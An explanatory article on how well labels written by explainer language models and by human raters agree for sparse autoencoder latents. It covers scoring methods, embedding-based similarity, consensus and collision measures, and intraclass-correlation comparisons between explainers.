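# How far explainer models and human raters agree on labels for sparse autoencoder latents

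## How a latent gets its label and where disagreement can enter

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts a person might understand. While a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Most of these numbers respond to several unrelated things. The SAE re-expresses the list as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned set, its dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent, though many papers call it a "feature".

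An SAE's encoder takes a list of activations $x$ and computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one latent. The decoder then reconstructs $x$ as $W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$. The SAE is trained to reconstruct $x$ closely with few non-zero entries in $f$. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE that maps 3,584 activations from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B model to 16,384 latents. Typically fewer than 1% of an SAE's latents are active on a given input.

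Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not label its latents. A person could label a latent by reading the texts that activate it, but SAEs have thousands or millions of latents, so researchers use a second language model, called the explainer. The explainer reads a sample of activating examples (stretches of text on which the latent is active) and writes a short description, which serves as the label. Another explainer or a person might describe the same latent differently, and the difference can arise at several points in this process.

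### One latent, from text to label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for labeling latents. They ran the language model and its SAE over ten million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent was active. The choice of text affects which latents get labels, because a latent that never fires gets none. In their 131,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of latents in an average layer never fired on this corpus, compared with only 1% on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data.

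Their first figure shows how one latent gets its label. The latent is active on fragments such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". In the full pipeline, the explainer, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, is given 40 examples of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. It is instructed to give a short answer and not to list alternatives. For this latent, the explainer wrote "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and added that they often indicate a return, a reversal or a shift.

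To test the label, another language model call, the scorer, receives it along with some new fragments and predicts which of them activate the latent. In the figure, the scorer answers yes to "We needed to go back to", to a fragment about the term "regression", and to "game species were driven". It answers no to a fragment about a baritone and one about students.

The same explainer can produce quite different labels for one latent depending on which examples it is given. Paulo and colleagues show a latent that the explainer, given only the strongest activations, described as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When the examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, the label also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scorers using it predicted the latent on whole texts with 93% accuracy, up from 74%. For another latent, the strongest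 examples produced a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 89%, while the broad sample produced a vague one about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 54%, barely better than guessing. A comparison of two explainers is therefore fair only if both are given the same examples.

### Four ways to score a label

Scorers can test a label in several ways, and four of them recur in this literature.

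For the **detection score**, the scorer reads the label and a mix of whole texts, then predicts which ones activate the latent. Some papers report plain accuracy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating text ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one.

For the **fuzzing score**, the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked. In some texts, the marked tokens are the ones on which the latent is active, and in others they are random. The scorer has to identify the correctly marked texts.

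The **simulation score** is the oldest of the four. The scorer predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The **purity score**, defined in *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), reverses the test. The scorer rates ordinary texts 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the labelled concept. *FADE* discards the unclear 1s, as does *Semantic Regexes* (2025), and ranks the remaining texts by how strongly the latent responds to each. The score is the average precision of that ranking, $\sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of texts above the $j$-th cut-off that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept texts that lie above it. One unit in *FADE* responds strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers its purity even though the label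 correctly describes part of what it responds to.

| Score | Range | Chance level | Median with a random label | Median with a Llama 3.1 70B label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Fuzzing | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Simulation | −1 to 1 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Purity | 0 to 1 | about the share of rated texts that express the concept | – | – |

The medians come from Paulo and colleagues, who gave scorers random labels as a baseline. Purity has no fixed chance level, because a latent unrelated to the concept would still score about 0.6 if 60% of the rated texts expressed that concept. Purity figures from different samples of text are therefore hard to compare.

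The scores measure different things and sometimes contradict each other. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that the explainer labelled as verbs connecting a subject to further information, mostly in formal or descriptive writing. The label scores 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. A scorer can use it to recognise a correctly marked "is", but it is too vague to pick out the sentences in which the latent fires. The label for another latent, web addresses with query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because simulation also requires the scorer to identify which part of the address is active. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

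### Who writes the labels in the open catalogues

Most readers will see these labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that gives each latent a page with its label and activating examples. The site hosts labels from several commercial models. Kim and colleagues took two sets of labels from it for the same 16,384 latents of Gemma 2 9B, one by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and the other by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In early 2025, Puri and colleagues had already described GPT-4o mini as widely used for this kind of work. Kim and colleagues document only one SAE, and other parts of the site may have labels from other models.

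Both are small models, and their low price is an obvious reason to use them. In July 2024 EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the open pipeline, estimated that labelling a million latents would cost $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The other large set comes from an open-weight explainer. Together with Neuronpedia, Paulo and colleagues released labels by Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B (with 16,000 and 131,000 latents) and on Llama 3.1 8B (with 262,000). Users of the Gemma SAEs can therefore find labels from different explainers for the same dictionary. But the explainers were not always given the same evidence. When Kim and colleagues compared their own Llama labels with the two Neuronpedia sets, they gave Llama 20 examples from across the range of activation strengths, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini had been given other inputs. Differences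 between labels in such a comparison may come from the explainer or from the examples.

### Three things that agreement can mean

Two labels can agree in meaning, or they can agree in their predictions, so that a reader with either label would expect the latent to fire on the same texts. Raters can also agree in their verdicts, for instance when two people both call a label good or both call a latent incoherent.

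The latent for movement and return shows how labels with similar meanings can lead to different predictions. A second explainer could reasonably have labelled it "going back", which is close in meaning to the original label and fits every activating fragment in the figure. But "game species were driven" describes movement with no obvious return, at least in the few words the figure shows. The scorer with the original label predicted that the latent would activate on this fragment, and a scorer with "going back" probably would not. Two raters who looked only at the activating examples might well approve both labels.

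A similar score also doesn't show whether two labels agree in either of the first two senses. Van der Ben and colleagues had one explainer, Google's Gemini Flash, label the same latent in Pythia-160M, a small open model, five times from different draws of examples. All five labels were about algebraic equations and had nearly identical wording. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The researchers attributed this range to the texts used for scoring, since the labels had hardly changed.

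They also found the reverse, where the labels differed but the scores were similar. For a latent in the larger Apertus-8B model, the same explainer wrote about headings and titles when its examples came from the Pile, attributed statements when they came from Wikipedia, and assembly code when they came from GitHub. Simulation scores stayed between 0.68 and 0.82. This doesn't show that the labels are interchangeable, because each went with its own corpus, and nobody checked whether the assembly-code label could be used to pick out the right Wikipedia sentences. The examples were hand-picked, so they show that wording and scores don't always change together, but not how often this happens.

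*C²R* (2026), a paper on a new way to train SAEs, had three people repeat a language model's labelling and judging task on 30 latents, with 450 predictions each. The people and GPT-5-mini matched on 97.3% of predictions, but the scores computed from those predictions correlated at only 0.74. The match rate rises when most texts are inactive, since two raters who predict "inactive" for nearly every text will usually agree. Agreement on predictions also doesn't show whether the people would have worded the label the same way or considered it good.

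### Why there is no answer key

These sources of disagreement matter more because there is no correct label to look up, since the SAE learned its latents without being given named concepts. The closest substitute is the record of real activations. A label is wrong if it predicts activity where the record shows none.

A label can pass that check and still be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. An ordinary test may miss the first mistake, because exposing it takes a text with "stop" in some other setting. Most latents are active in less than 0.1% of a corpus, as Paulo and colleagues point out, so a random non-activating text will hardly ever contain such a near miss. Both labels can get respectable scores, so the scores alone don't show which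 one describes the latent.

Some latents may also have no good label that describes the text they respond to. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation but responds to text with no simple pattern. An explainer that sees only activating examples has to guess at a pattern in that text, and two explainers may reasonably guess differently.

Kim and colleagues use agreement between explainers as a proxy for a label's reliability. They borrow the idea from qualitative research, where several people code the same interviews separately and treat a shared reading as more reliable. Independent explainers are unlikely to make the same mistake, but language models that learned from similar text and look at similar examples are not very independent. Kim and colleagues concede that a consensus may reflect shared biases, and they check it against detection,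 fuzzing and a third score based on text similarity.

Kim and colleagues also showed the labels to three experts. For one latent, the explainers had converged on "careful examination of records". An expert who could find no pattern in the examples reread the texts with that phrase in mind, found several mismatches and marked the label as needing revision. There was no answer key for grading the experts either, so Kim and colleagues assembled a reference set of 233 latents, in which one of the paper's authors made the final decision after reading a language model's reasons. They describe the result as that author's interpretation, not as ground truth.

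## Measuring whether two labels say the same thing

Nobody can look up the correct label for a latent, so researchers compare labels with each other instead. The easiest methods score how similar two labels for the same latent are from their wording alone, without testing either label on new text.

Counting shared words is a poor way to measure whether two labels mean the same thing. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) give the example of "people like foreign cars", which older word-overlap measures match more closely with "people like visiting places abroad" than with "consumers prefer imported cars". The same problem would arise with two explainers that use different vocabularies, so researchers use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists.

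### Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings

Van der Ben and colleagues embedded their labels with E5-small-v2, a small open model that turns any short English text into 384 numbers. The model first computes a list for each token, and the average of these lists stands for the whole label. The similarity of two labels with embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

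The cosine is 1 when the two lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Embedding a label as a single point loses detail. "The word stop" and "stop after don't", the too-broad and too-narrow labels from EleutherAI's example, predict different texts, but their embeddings are probably close because they share a subject and a key word. Van der Ben and colleagues labelled one Pythia-160M latent four times, each time with examples from a different corpus. Three labels were about bacteria and disease, and the fourth, from GitHub code, was about computer viruses, yet the average cosine similarity among the four was 0.864. The researchers suggest that the latent captures a broad concept of infection that spans both domains, which may be right. Still, a reader who had only the label "specific bacterial species" would not expect the latent to fire on comments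 in source code.

The bigger problem is that, in practice, E5's scores hardly ever fall in the lower part of the range. On Hugging Face's *E5-small-v2* page, the model's developers say its cosines lie between about 0.7 and 1.0, and call this "known and expected behavior". In the forum post *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, GiliGold tried to find dissimilar texts for another E5 model and couldn't get a score below 0.7. A sentence about company profits and one about painting scored 0.75, "armadillo" and "read" 0.79, and "beautiful" and "wound" 0.85.

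The cause is the temperature, a constant used in training. E5 is trained to pick out a text's true partner from a set of wrong ones, and its training loss divides each cosine by the temperature before comparing them. In the thread *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, one of E5's developers gives the temperature as 0.01, against a default of 0.05 for the popular sentence-transformers models. At 0.01, a lead of 0.05 in cosine makes the true partner $e^5$, or about 150, times as likely as its rival. At 0.05, the same lead makes it only 2.7 times as likely. Pushing unrelated texts further apart therefore does little to reduce E5's loss. Its developers say that this does no harm in search, where only the order of the scores matters, but it does matter when deciding whether 0.85 counts as agreement.

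The developers also advise users to put "query: " before each text when measuring similarity, because the model was trained on texts that began this way and does worse without the prefix. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the averaging step but don't mention the prefix, so anyone repeating their measurement should run it with and without the prefix.

### BERTScore

BERTScore avoids the single average. It keeps a separate embedding for every token, computed in context, so that the same word gets different numbers in different sentences. Each token in one text is then paired with whichever token in the other text is most similar to it. Call one text the reference, with $m$ tokens, and the other the candidate, with $n$ tokens, and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine between the embeddings of the $i$-th reference token and the $j$-th candidate token. Zhang and colleagues then compute three numbers:

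$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i} s_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall, $R$, is high when everything in the reference has a counterpart in the candidate, and precision, $P$, is high when the candidate adds nothing that is missing from the reference. Neither label is really the reference here, but $F$ is the same whichever one we choose as the reference.

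In this example, the reference label is "plural nouns", the candidate is "plural animate nouns", and each word is one token. The similarities are invented, but the arithmetic is typical. If "plural" and "nouns" each match their counterparts at 0.96, and the best match for "animate" is 0.84, then recall is 0.96, precision is (0.96 + 0.84 + 0.96) / 3 = 0.92, and $F$ is 0.94. Adding "animate" excludes nouns such as "tables" and "ideas", which changes the texts the label covers but barely changes the score. By default every token has equal weight, so "animate" counts as much as "often" or "the" would. An optional setting gives rare words more weight.

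Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and captioning systems and found that it agreed more closely with human judgments than earlier measures did. This is good evidence for using it on translations, but comparing two labels for a latent is different because the labels are not translations of the same source sentence, and a small difference in scope can matter more than it would in a caption.

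BERTScore has a narrow range too, at least with RoBERTa-large, the language model that van der Ben and colleagues used to compute it. On PyPI's *BERTScore* page, the developers say that good and bad examples get very similar scores with RoBERTa models. To correct for this, they average the score over a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline $b$, then convert each raw score $F$ to $(F - b)/(1 - b)$, so that a random pair scores about 0. In the page's example, the correction lowers a score from 0.9593 to 0.7590, which implies a baseline of about 0.831, so two unrelated English sentences would get a raw score of about 0.83.

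### What a similarity of 0.85 is worth

Van der Ben and colleagues applied both measures in four experiments, changing one thing at a time. In the first, Google's Gemini Flash rewrote its own labels three times with instructions to keep the exact meaning. In the second, it labelled each latent five times, each time from ten examples drawn at random from the hundred strongest. In the third, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini labelled each latent from the same ten examples. In the fourth, the examples came from four corpora. Each experiment covered between 159 and 267 latents per model.

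| What changed between the labels | Cosine, Pythia-160M | Cosine, Apertus-8B | BERTScore, Pythia-160M | BERTScore, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only (paraphrases) | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| Draw of examples | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Explainer | 0.853 | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.841 |
| Corpus | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.844 | 0.832 |

A cosine of 0.853 between two explainers' labels is hard to interpret without a baseline, the average cosine between their labels for unrelated latents. This is easy to compute by pairing Gemini's label for one latent with GPT-4o mini's label for another, chosen at random, and averaging over many such pairs, but Van der Ben and colleagues don't report it. A baseline of 0.75 would mean the explainers agree quite well, while one of 0.84 would mean they hardly agree at all. The true baseline could well be towards the upper end of that range,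 because labels are all short descriptions of text in a similar style and so resemble each other more than random sentences do.

The researchers' own examples give a rough idea of how high the cosine can be between labels that seem different. One latent in Apertus-8B got labels about titles and headings, the end of a phrase, passive constructions and assembly code, depending on the corpus. The researchers could see no common concept in these labels, yet their average cosine was 0.814. The Apertus latent described earlier, whose labels ranged from headings to assembly code, reached 0.836. The average for two explainers on that model was 0.841, with a standard deviation of 0.034. Neither example is a reliable baseline, because both latents were hand-picked and the labels being compared describe the same latent, but the two scores make it hard to interpret 0.841 as agreement.

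BERTScore supports the same conclusion. The published scores' narrow range suggests that they are uncorrected. If so, correcting them with the baseline of 0.831 gives the two explainers a score of 0.11 on Pythia and 0.06 on Apertus. Fresh draws score 0.25 and 0.19, and paraphrases score 0.55 on both. Labels from different corpora score 0.08 on Pythia and almost exactly 0 on Apertus, where 0 is the expected score for random sentences. The baseline comes from ordinary web text, so one computed from labels might lower these scores further.

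The order of the rows is more reliable than the values, and it is the same for both models and both measures. Changing the explainer while keeping the examples fixed changed the wording of the labels more than giving one explainer different examples did. The gap is about 0.04 in cosine, which is too large to be sampling noise with more than 250 latents per model in the explainer comparison.

It is less clear how much of this difference is in meaning, because GPT-4o mini tends to write longer labels than Gemini Flash, and both measures respond to length and style as well as content. The paraphrases don't resolve this, because Gemini wrote both the originals and the rewrites and may have used similar phrasing in both. A fairer test would have one model rewrite both explainers' labels in the same style and at the same length before comparing them.

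This also affects an argument that van der Ben and colleagues make from the table. They call the similarities high in every condition and conclude that similar labels don't guarantee stable scores. Their near-identical algebra labels support that conclusion, because the simulation scores for those labels varied widely. An average similarity of 0.85 on this scale adds little support.

### Counting the phrases that explainers share

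Kim and colleagues use a consensus score to measure agreement among the three labels that Llama, GPT-4o mini and Gemini wrote for each latent. A program splits each label into phrases at clause boundaries, embeds every phrase, and groups phrases with similar embeddings into clusters. The phrase nearest the middle of each cluster serves as the cluster's description.

The score depends on how many explainers contribute to each cluster. A long label should not count for more than a short one, so if explainer $e$ produced $p_e$ phrases, each has the weight $1/p_e$. With $N$ explainers, of which $|E_k|$ have a phrase in cluster $C_k$, the score is

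$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\frac{|E_k| - 1}{N - 1}\sum_{(e,j)\in C_k}\frac{1}{p_e}$$

where $(e,j)$ stands for the $j$-th phrase of explainer $e$. For three explainers, a cluster with phrases from all of them counts in full, a cluster with phrases from two counts half, and a cluster with phrases from only one counts for nothing.

Suppose explainer A writes "verbs of return, often in formal writing", B writes "going back", and C writes "returning to an earlier place, in formal contexts". A's and C's labels have two phrases each, weighted 0.5 per phrase, and B's label has one phrase, weighted 1. The three phrases about returning form one cluster, which contributes 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2. The two phrases about formality form another cluster with a total weight of 1, which is halved to 0.5 because B's label has no phrase in it. The score is (2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83.

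Unlike a single cosine, clustering shows where the explainers agree and where they differ, and a reader can check the clusters by eye. It also has a natural zero point, which occurs when no cluster contains more than one explainer.

But the formula treats all phrases as equally informative. If three explainers each name a different concept and then add the generic phrase "often in formal writing", the shared phrase has a weight of 0.5 from each explainer. The consensus score is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, although the explainers disagree completely about what the latent responds to. If two explainers instead write the same specific phrase and nothing else, while the third writes something unrelated, the score is only 0.33, even though two of the three agree exactly.

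The result also depends on how similar two phrases must be to share a cluster. If the threshold is loose enough, all the phrases end up in one cluster and the score is 1, whatever the labels contain. Running the same program on labels from three different latents would show how much consensus arises by chance. A low score for labels of the same latent doesn't necessarily mean that the explainers interpreted the evidence differently, because Llama worked from different examples than GPT-4o mini and Gemini did.

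### One label for a hundred latents

Vaguer labels match more easily, and padding is a mild form of this problem. If two explainers both describe a latent as "nouns in various contexts", their agreement is near-perfect on every measure discussed so far, even though the label would fit thousands of other latents equally well.

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) measured how often this kind of overlap occurs in labels written by people by counting how many latents had exactly the same label. The 722 latents came from SAEs on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Samuel Marks and colleagues had labelled the latents by hand for a study of how such latents work together.

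The 722 latents had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents, followed by "plural animate nouns" with 36. The ten most common labels covered 38.9% of the set. Identifying one latent out of 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits, and the labels supplied 6.65 bits on average. The remaining uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely latents.

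Latents that shared the short label "plural nouns" also differed in ways the label doesn't show. In optional notes, the annotators described some as active in algebra or scientific contexts, others as active in several languages, and others as predicting words such as "are" and "were".

An explainer could agree with these annotators on many latents without reading a single example. If it wrote "plural nouns" for every latent, it would match the human label word for word on 101 of 722, or 14%. On another 92 latents, the human label was "plural animate nouns", "plural inanimate nouns", "plural NPs" (noun phrases) or "plural subjects", which an embedding model would probably place close to "plural nouns". The constant answer would then look like good or perfect agreement on 27% of the set.

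However, these rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary catalogues. The set contains many latents for grammatical number, so it has far more near neighbours than a random sample would. It also mixes two models and many layers, and 60 of the 106 labels used more than once appear in at least two layers. Two latents in different layers can both be correctly labelled "plural nouns", and someone searching a single SAE would never confuse them. McCann accepts that some of the repetition may reflect real redundancy in the model.

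McCann tested no machine-written labels but expects them to collide at least as often as human labels, reasoning that explainers draw on a narrower range of descriptions than experts do. This is plausible but not obvious. The human labels averaged three words, while van der Ben and colleagues asked their explainers for one or two sentences. Longer labels will rarely be identical, so the collisions would mostly be between labels that are worded differently but equally unspecific, and a count of exact matches like McCann's would miss them.

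Prediction scores alone don't solve the problem. The inactive texts in a detection test rarely include near misses, so the label "plural nouns" can score well for each of a hundred latents. McCann suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of latents that share it, which would cut the score for "plural nouns" by a factor of 101. This adjustment takes almost no computation, but an explainer could avoid the penalty by adding a meaningless word to make each label unique.

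### Matching a label to the right latent

McCann's other proposal, a discrimination score, is harder to evade. For each target latent, the procedure finds the $k$ others in the set that are active on the most similar texts. It then pairs texts that activate the target but not one of these neighbours with texts that do the reverse. A language model reads the target's label and estimates how likely the target is to fire on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the target's text gets the higher estimate. A label that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5, however accurate it is. McCann estimates that using eight neighbours and four pairs for each takes about 32 times as much computation as an ordinary detection score. The paper reports no results from the procedure.

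A small change turns this into a test of agreement between explainers. Two explainers label all the latents in one SAE from the same examples. For a chosen latent, a reader (a person or a language model) sees the second explainer's label, along with the first explainer's labels for that latent and its eight nearest neighbours, in random order. The reader then picks which of the first explainer's nine labels belongs to the same latent as the second explainer's label. Guessing succeeds one time in nine, or 11%.

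Agreeing on a vague label doesn't help two explainers pass this test. If both call a latent "plural nouns" and the first explainer also gives that label to the neighbouring latents, the reader can only guess which latent is meant, even though the cosine between the two labels is 1. Labels with no words in common can still pass if they pick out the same latent. For example, "going back" and "verbs of return" would pass as long as none of the neighbouring latents is also about returning.

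Two additional runs would make the result easier to interpret. In one, the first explainer also writes the second label, using a new sample of examples. This shows how well readers can match two labels from the same explainer, which is the most one could reasonably expect for labels from different explainers. In the other, the nine options are sets of activating texts that neither explainer has seen. If readers can match the second explainer's labels to the right texts but not to the first explainer's labels, the problem is probably with the first explainer. A sample of 100 latents would estimate the success rate to within about 10 percentage points, enough to distinguish 80% from 50%.

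The choice of neighbours strongly affects how hard and how fair the task is. Random latents would make it too easy, because almost any label can distinguish a latent for plural nouns from one for algebra. Very close neighbours can make it unfair. Kim and colleagues describe two latents in Gemma 2 9B, one active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "static", and the other only on "state". An explainer might reasonably label the first "words that begin with sta", which also fits the second. A failure on such a pair reflects how the SAE divided up the words more than how well the explainers did. McCann expects that different ways of choosing neighbours would rank labels in much the same order, but hasn't checked.

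Another version of this test needs no reader. For each of the second explainer's labels, it ranks all of the first explainer's labels by cosine similarity and records how often the label for the same latent ranks first. This uses only the order of the scores, as E5's developers recommend, and builds in a comparison with unrelated latents. Anyone with two sets of labels for one SAE, such as the GPT-4o mini and Gemini sets on Neuronpedia, could run it in minutes. It would still miss differences in scope that embeddings don't capture well, so a reader would have to judge the close cases.

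## Replacing the explainer while the rest stays fixed

Another way to compare two labels for a latent is to test how well each one predicts where the latent fires. Van der Ben and colleagues ran this test on the same Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini labels whose wording they had compared. They changed only the explainer, so a difference between two scores should come from the labels or from noise in the test.

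### Ten examples, two explainers, one scorer

The researchers took 10,000 32-token passages from the Pile and chose latents at random from one SAE for Pythia-160M and one for Apertus-8B. The Pythia SAE covers layer 8 and has 16,384 latents, and the Apertus SAE covers layer 16 and has 65,536. Many latents never fire in so little text, so the researchers drew 300 candidates for Pythia and 2,000 for Apertus to find about 250 active ones in each. For every latent, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini received the same ten passages, those with the strongest activations, and the same request for a one- or two-sentence description. Gemini Flash then scored both sets of labels.

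For the detection score, the scorer reads the label with ten activating texts and ten random inactive ones and answers yes or no to each text. With yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of the fraction of activating texts that get a yes and the fraction of inactive texts that get a no. One changed answer therefore moves the score by 0.05. It can move the score by more when a latent has fewer than ten activating texts, as nearly half of the latents did in a similar sample from the same SAEs.

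The researchers call their test texts held-out, but in the appendix they describe both the explainer's examples and the activating test texts as the ten that activate the latent most strongly. The explainers may therefore have seen some of the texts later used to test their labels. That would help both explainers equally, but it would hide mistakes about how the latent behaves on weaker examples.

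### How the intraclass correlation works

If a latent scores well with one explainer's label, does it also score well with the other's? The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this by splitting the variance of the scores into stable differences between latents and changes within each latent:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

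Suppose three latents score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 with the first explainer's labels, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 with the second's. Only the middle latent's score changes. Its two scores have a variance of 0.02 and the other latents' scores have none, so the average within-latent variance is 0.0067. The latents' average scores are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which have a variance of 0.01. Averaging two scores halves the noise variance, so 0.0033 of that 0.01 is noise. Subtracting it leaves 0.0067 for the stable differences between latents, and the ICC is 0.0067 / (0.0067 + 0.0067) = 0.5.

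Now suppose the scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 with the first explainer, and 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 with the second. The middle latent's score still changes by 0.2, but the ICC rises to 0.93 because the latents' scores are much further apart. A low ICC can mean that the scores changed a lot between explainers, or that they hardly differed between latents.

The ICC has several versions. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, distinguish absolute agreement, which falls when one rater scores every item higher by the same amount, from consistency, which is unaffected. If three latents score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 with one explainer and 0.1 more with the other, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute agreement ICC is 0.67. Van der Ben and colleagues use absolute agreement for the explainers. They call an ICC of at least 0.75 good, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, and anything lower poor,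 though Liljequist and colleagues advise judging an ICC by what the scores will be used for.

### Similar averages, different latents

| Score | Pythia means, Gemini / GPT-4o mini | Pythia ICC (95% interval) | Apertus means, Gemini / GPT-4o mini | Apertus ICC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.643 / 0.637 | 0.747 (0.591 to 0.854) | 0.617 / 0.623 | 0.846 (0.796 to 0.886) |
| Simulation | 0.740 / 0.753 | 0.568 (0.362 to 0.728) | 0.672 / 0.709 | 0.435 (0.250 to 0.615) |
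| Purity | 0.621 / 0.615 | 0.480 (0.318 to 0.627) | 0.564 / 0.589 | 0.289 (0.140 to 0.436) |
| Fuzzing | 0.555 / 0.550 | 0.295 (−0.133 to 0.647) | 0.520 / 0.525 | 0.129 (−0.125 to 0.370) |

The two explainers' labels get similar scores on average. The largest gap between their means is 0.037, for simulation on Apertus. But for purity on Apertus, the ICC is only 0.29, meaning that stable differences between latents make up 29% of the variance, so a latent's score with one explainer's label only weakly predicts its score with the other's.

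Detection scores are the most consistent when the explainer is replaced, but they also have a narrow range, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, the value of a single answer. Together with the ICCs, this implies that the two labels for a latent typically differ by about 0.04 in detection score on Pythia and 0.03 on Apertus. Most latents therefore kept their score to within about one answer in twenty. The labels do agree on this measure, but a test with so few texts would miss many smaller differences between them.

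The fuzzing results probably reflect the test more than the explainers. The average scores are barely above 0.5, which is chance, whereas Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.76 with labels from Llama 3.1 70B. If a scorer gives nearly every text the same answer, the score will be close to 0.5 whatever the label. The scores then have few stable differences between latents for a second explainer to reproduce, so the ICC will be low even if both explainers wrote excellent labels.

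GPT-4o mini's longer labels could also have affected the comparison, so van der Ben and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of ten words per label. The limit lowered both explainers' simulation scores on Apertus and made little difference on Pythia. But they compared only the averages from this run, so the results don't show whether labels of equal length would agree better on individual latents.

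### Which latents come out on top

Researchers often want the few latents with the best scores, for instance to study them by hand or use them to steer a model. To see whether two explainers would lead to the same choice, van der Ben and colleagues compared the top of each ranking. The Jaccard overlap of two lists is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of $k$ latents share $s$, the overlap is

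$$J = \frac{s}{2k - s}$$

Two random lists of $k$ latents from a pool of $N$ share $k^2/N$ latents on average. Substituting this for $s$ gives a chance overlap of $k/(2N-k)$, and the lift is the observed overlap divided by the chance overlap.

With 266 latents, for example, two top-ten lists that share five latents have an overlap of 5/15 = 0.33. The chance overlap is 10/522 = 0.019, so the lift is about 17. Half of each list is missing from the other, so a lift of 17 does not mean near-perfect agreement. Identical lists would have a lift of 52.

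The published lifts can be converted into numbers of shared latents, which are easier to interpret. The lifts correspond to whole numbers of shared latents if the pools held 248 latents on Pythia and 177 on Apertus. The comparison of wording had 266 and 256, so nearly a third of the Apertus latents seem to have dropped out before the ranking.

| Score | Shared in top 10, Pythia | Shared in top 20, Pythia | Shared in top 10, Apertus | Shared in top 20, Apertus |
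|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Simulation | 4 | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| Purity | 6 | 13 | 2 | 7 |
| Fuzzing | 3 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| Expected by chance | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

Every count of shared latents is above chance, but on Apertus the two explainers agree on only about a third of the top twenty latents, whichever score is used. The top-ten counts are very uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for detection on Pythia runs from zero to three shared latents.

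Detection has the highest ICC on Pythia but the lowest top-ten overlap. These can differ because the ICC uses every latent, while the top-ten list depends on small differences among the highest-scoring latents. Detection scores move in steps of about 0.05, so many latents probably tie near the cut-off, and a single changed answer can move a latent on or off the list. A researcher who needs ten well-labelled latents shouldn't rely on this ranking, even though the scores are fairly stable.

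### Changing the examples, the corpus or the wording

Van der Ben and colleagues also kept Gemini Flash as the explainer and changed other parts of the process. The table gives the ICC for each change, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Detection | Simulation | Purity | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only (paraphrases) | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.650 / 0.849 | 0.240 / 0.267 |
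| Explainer | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.480 / 0.289 | 0.295 / 0.129 |
| Corpus | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.122 / 0.110 | 0.076 / 0.018 |
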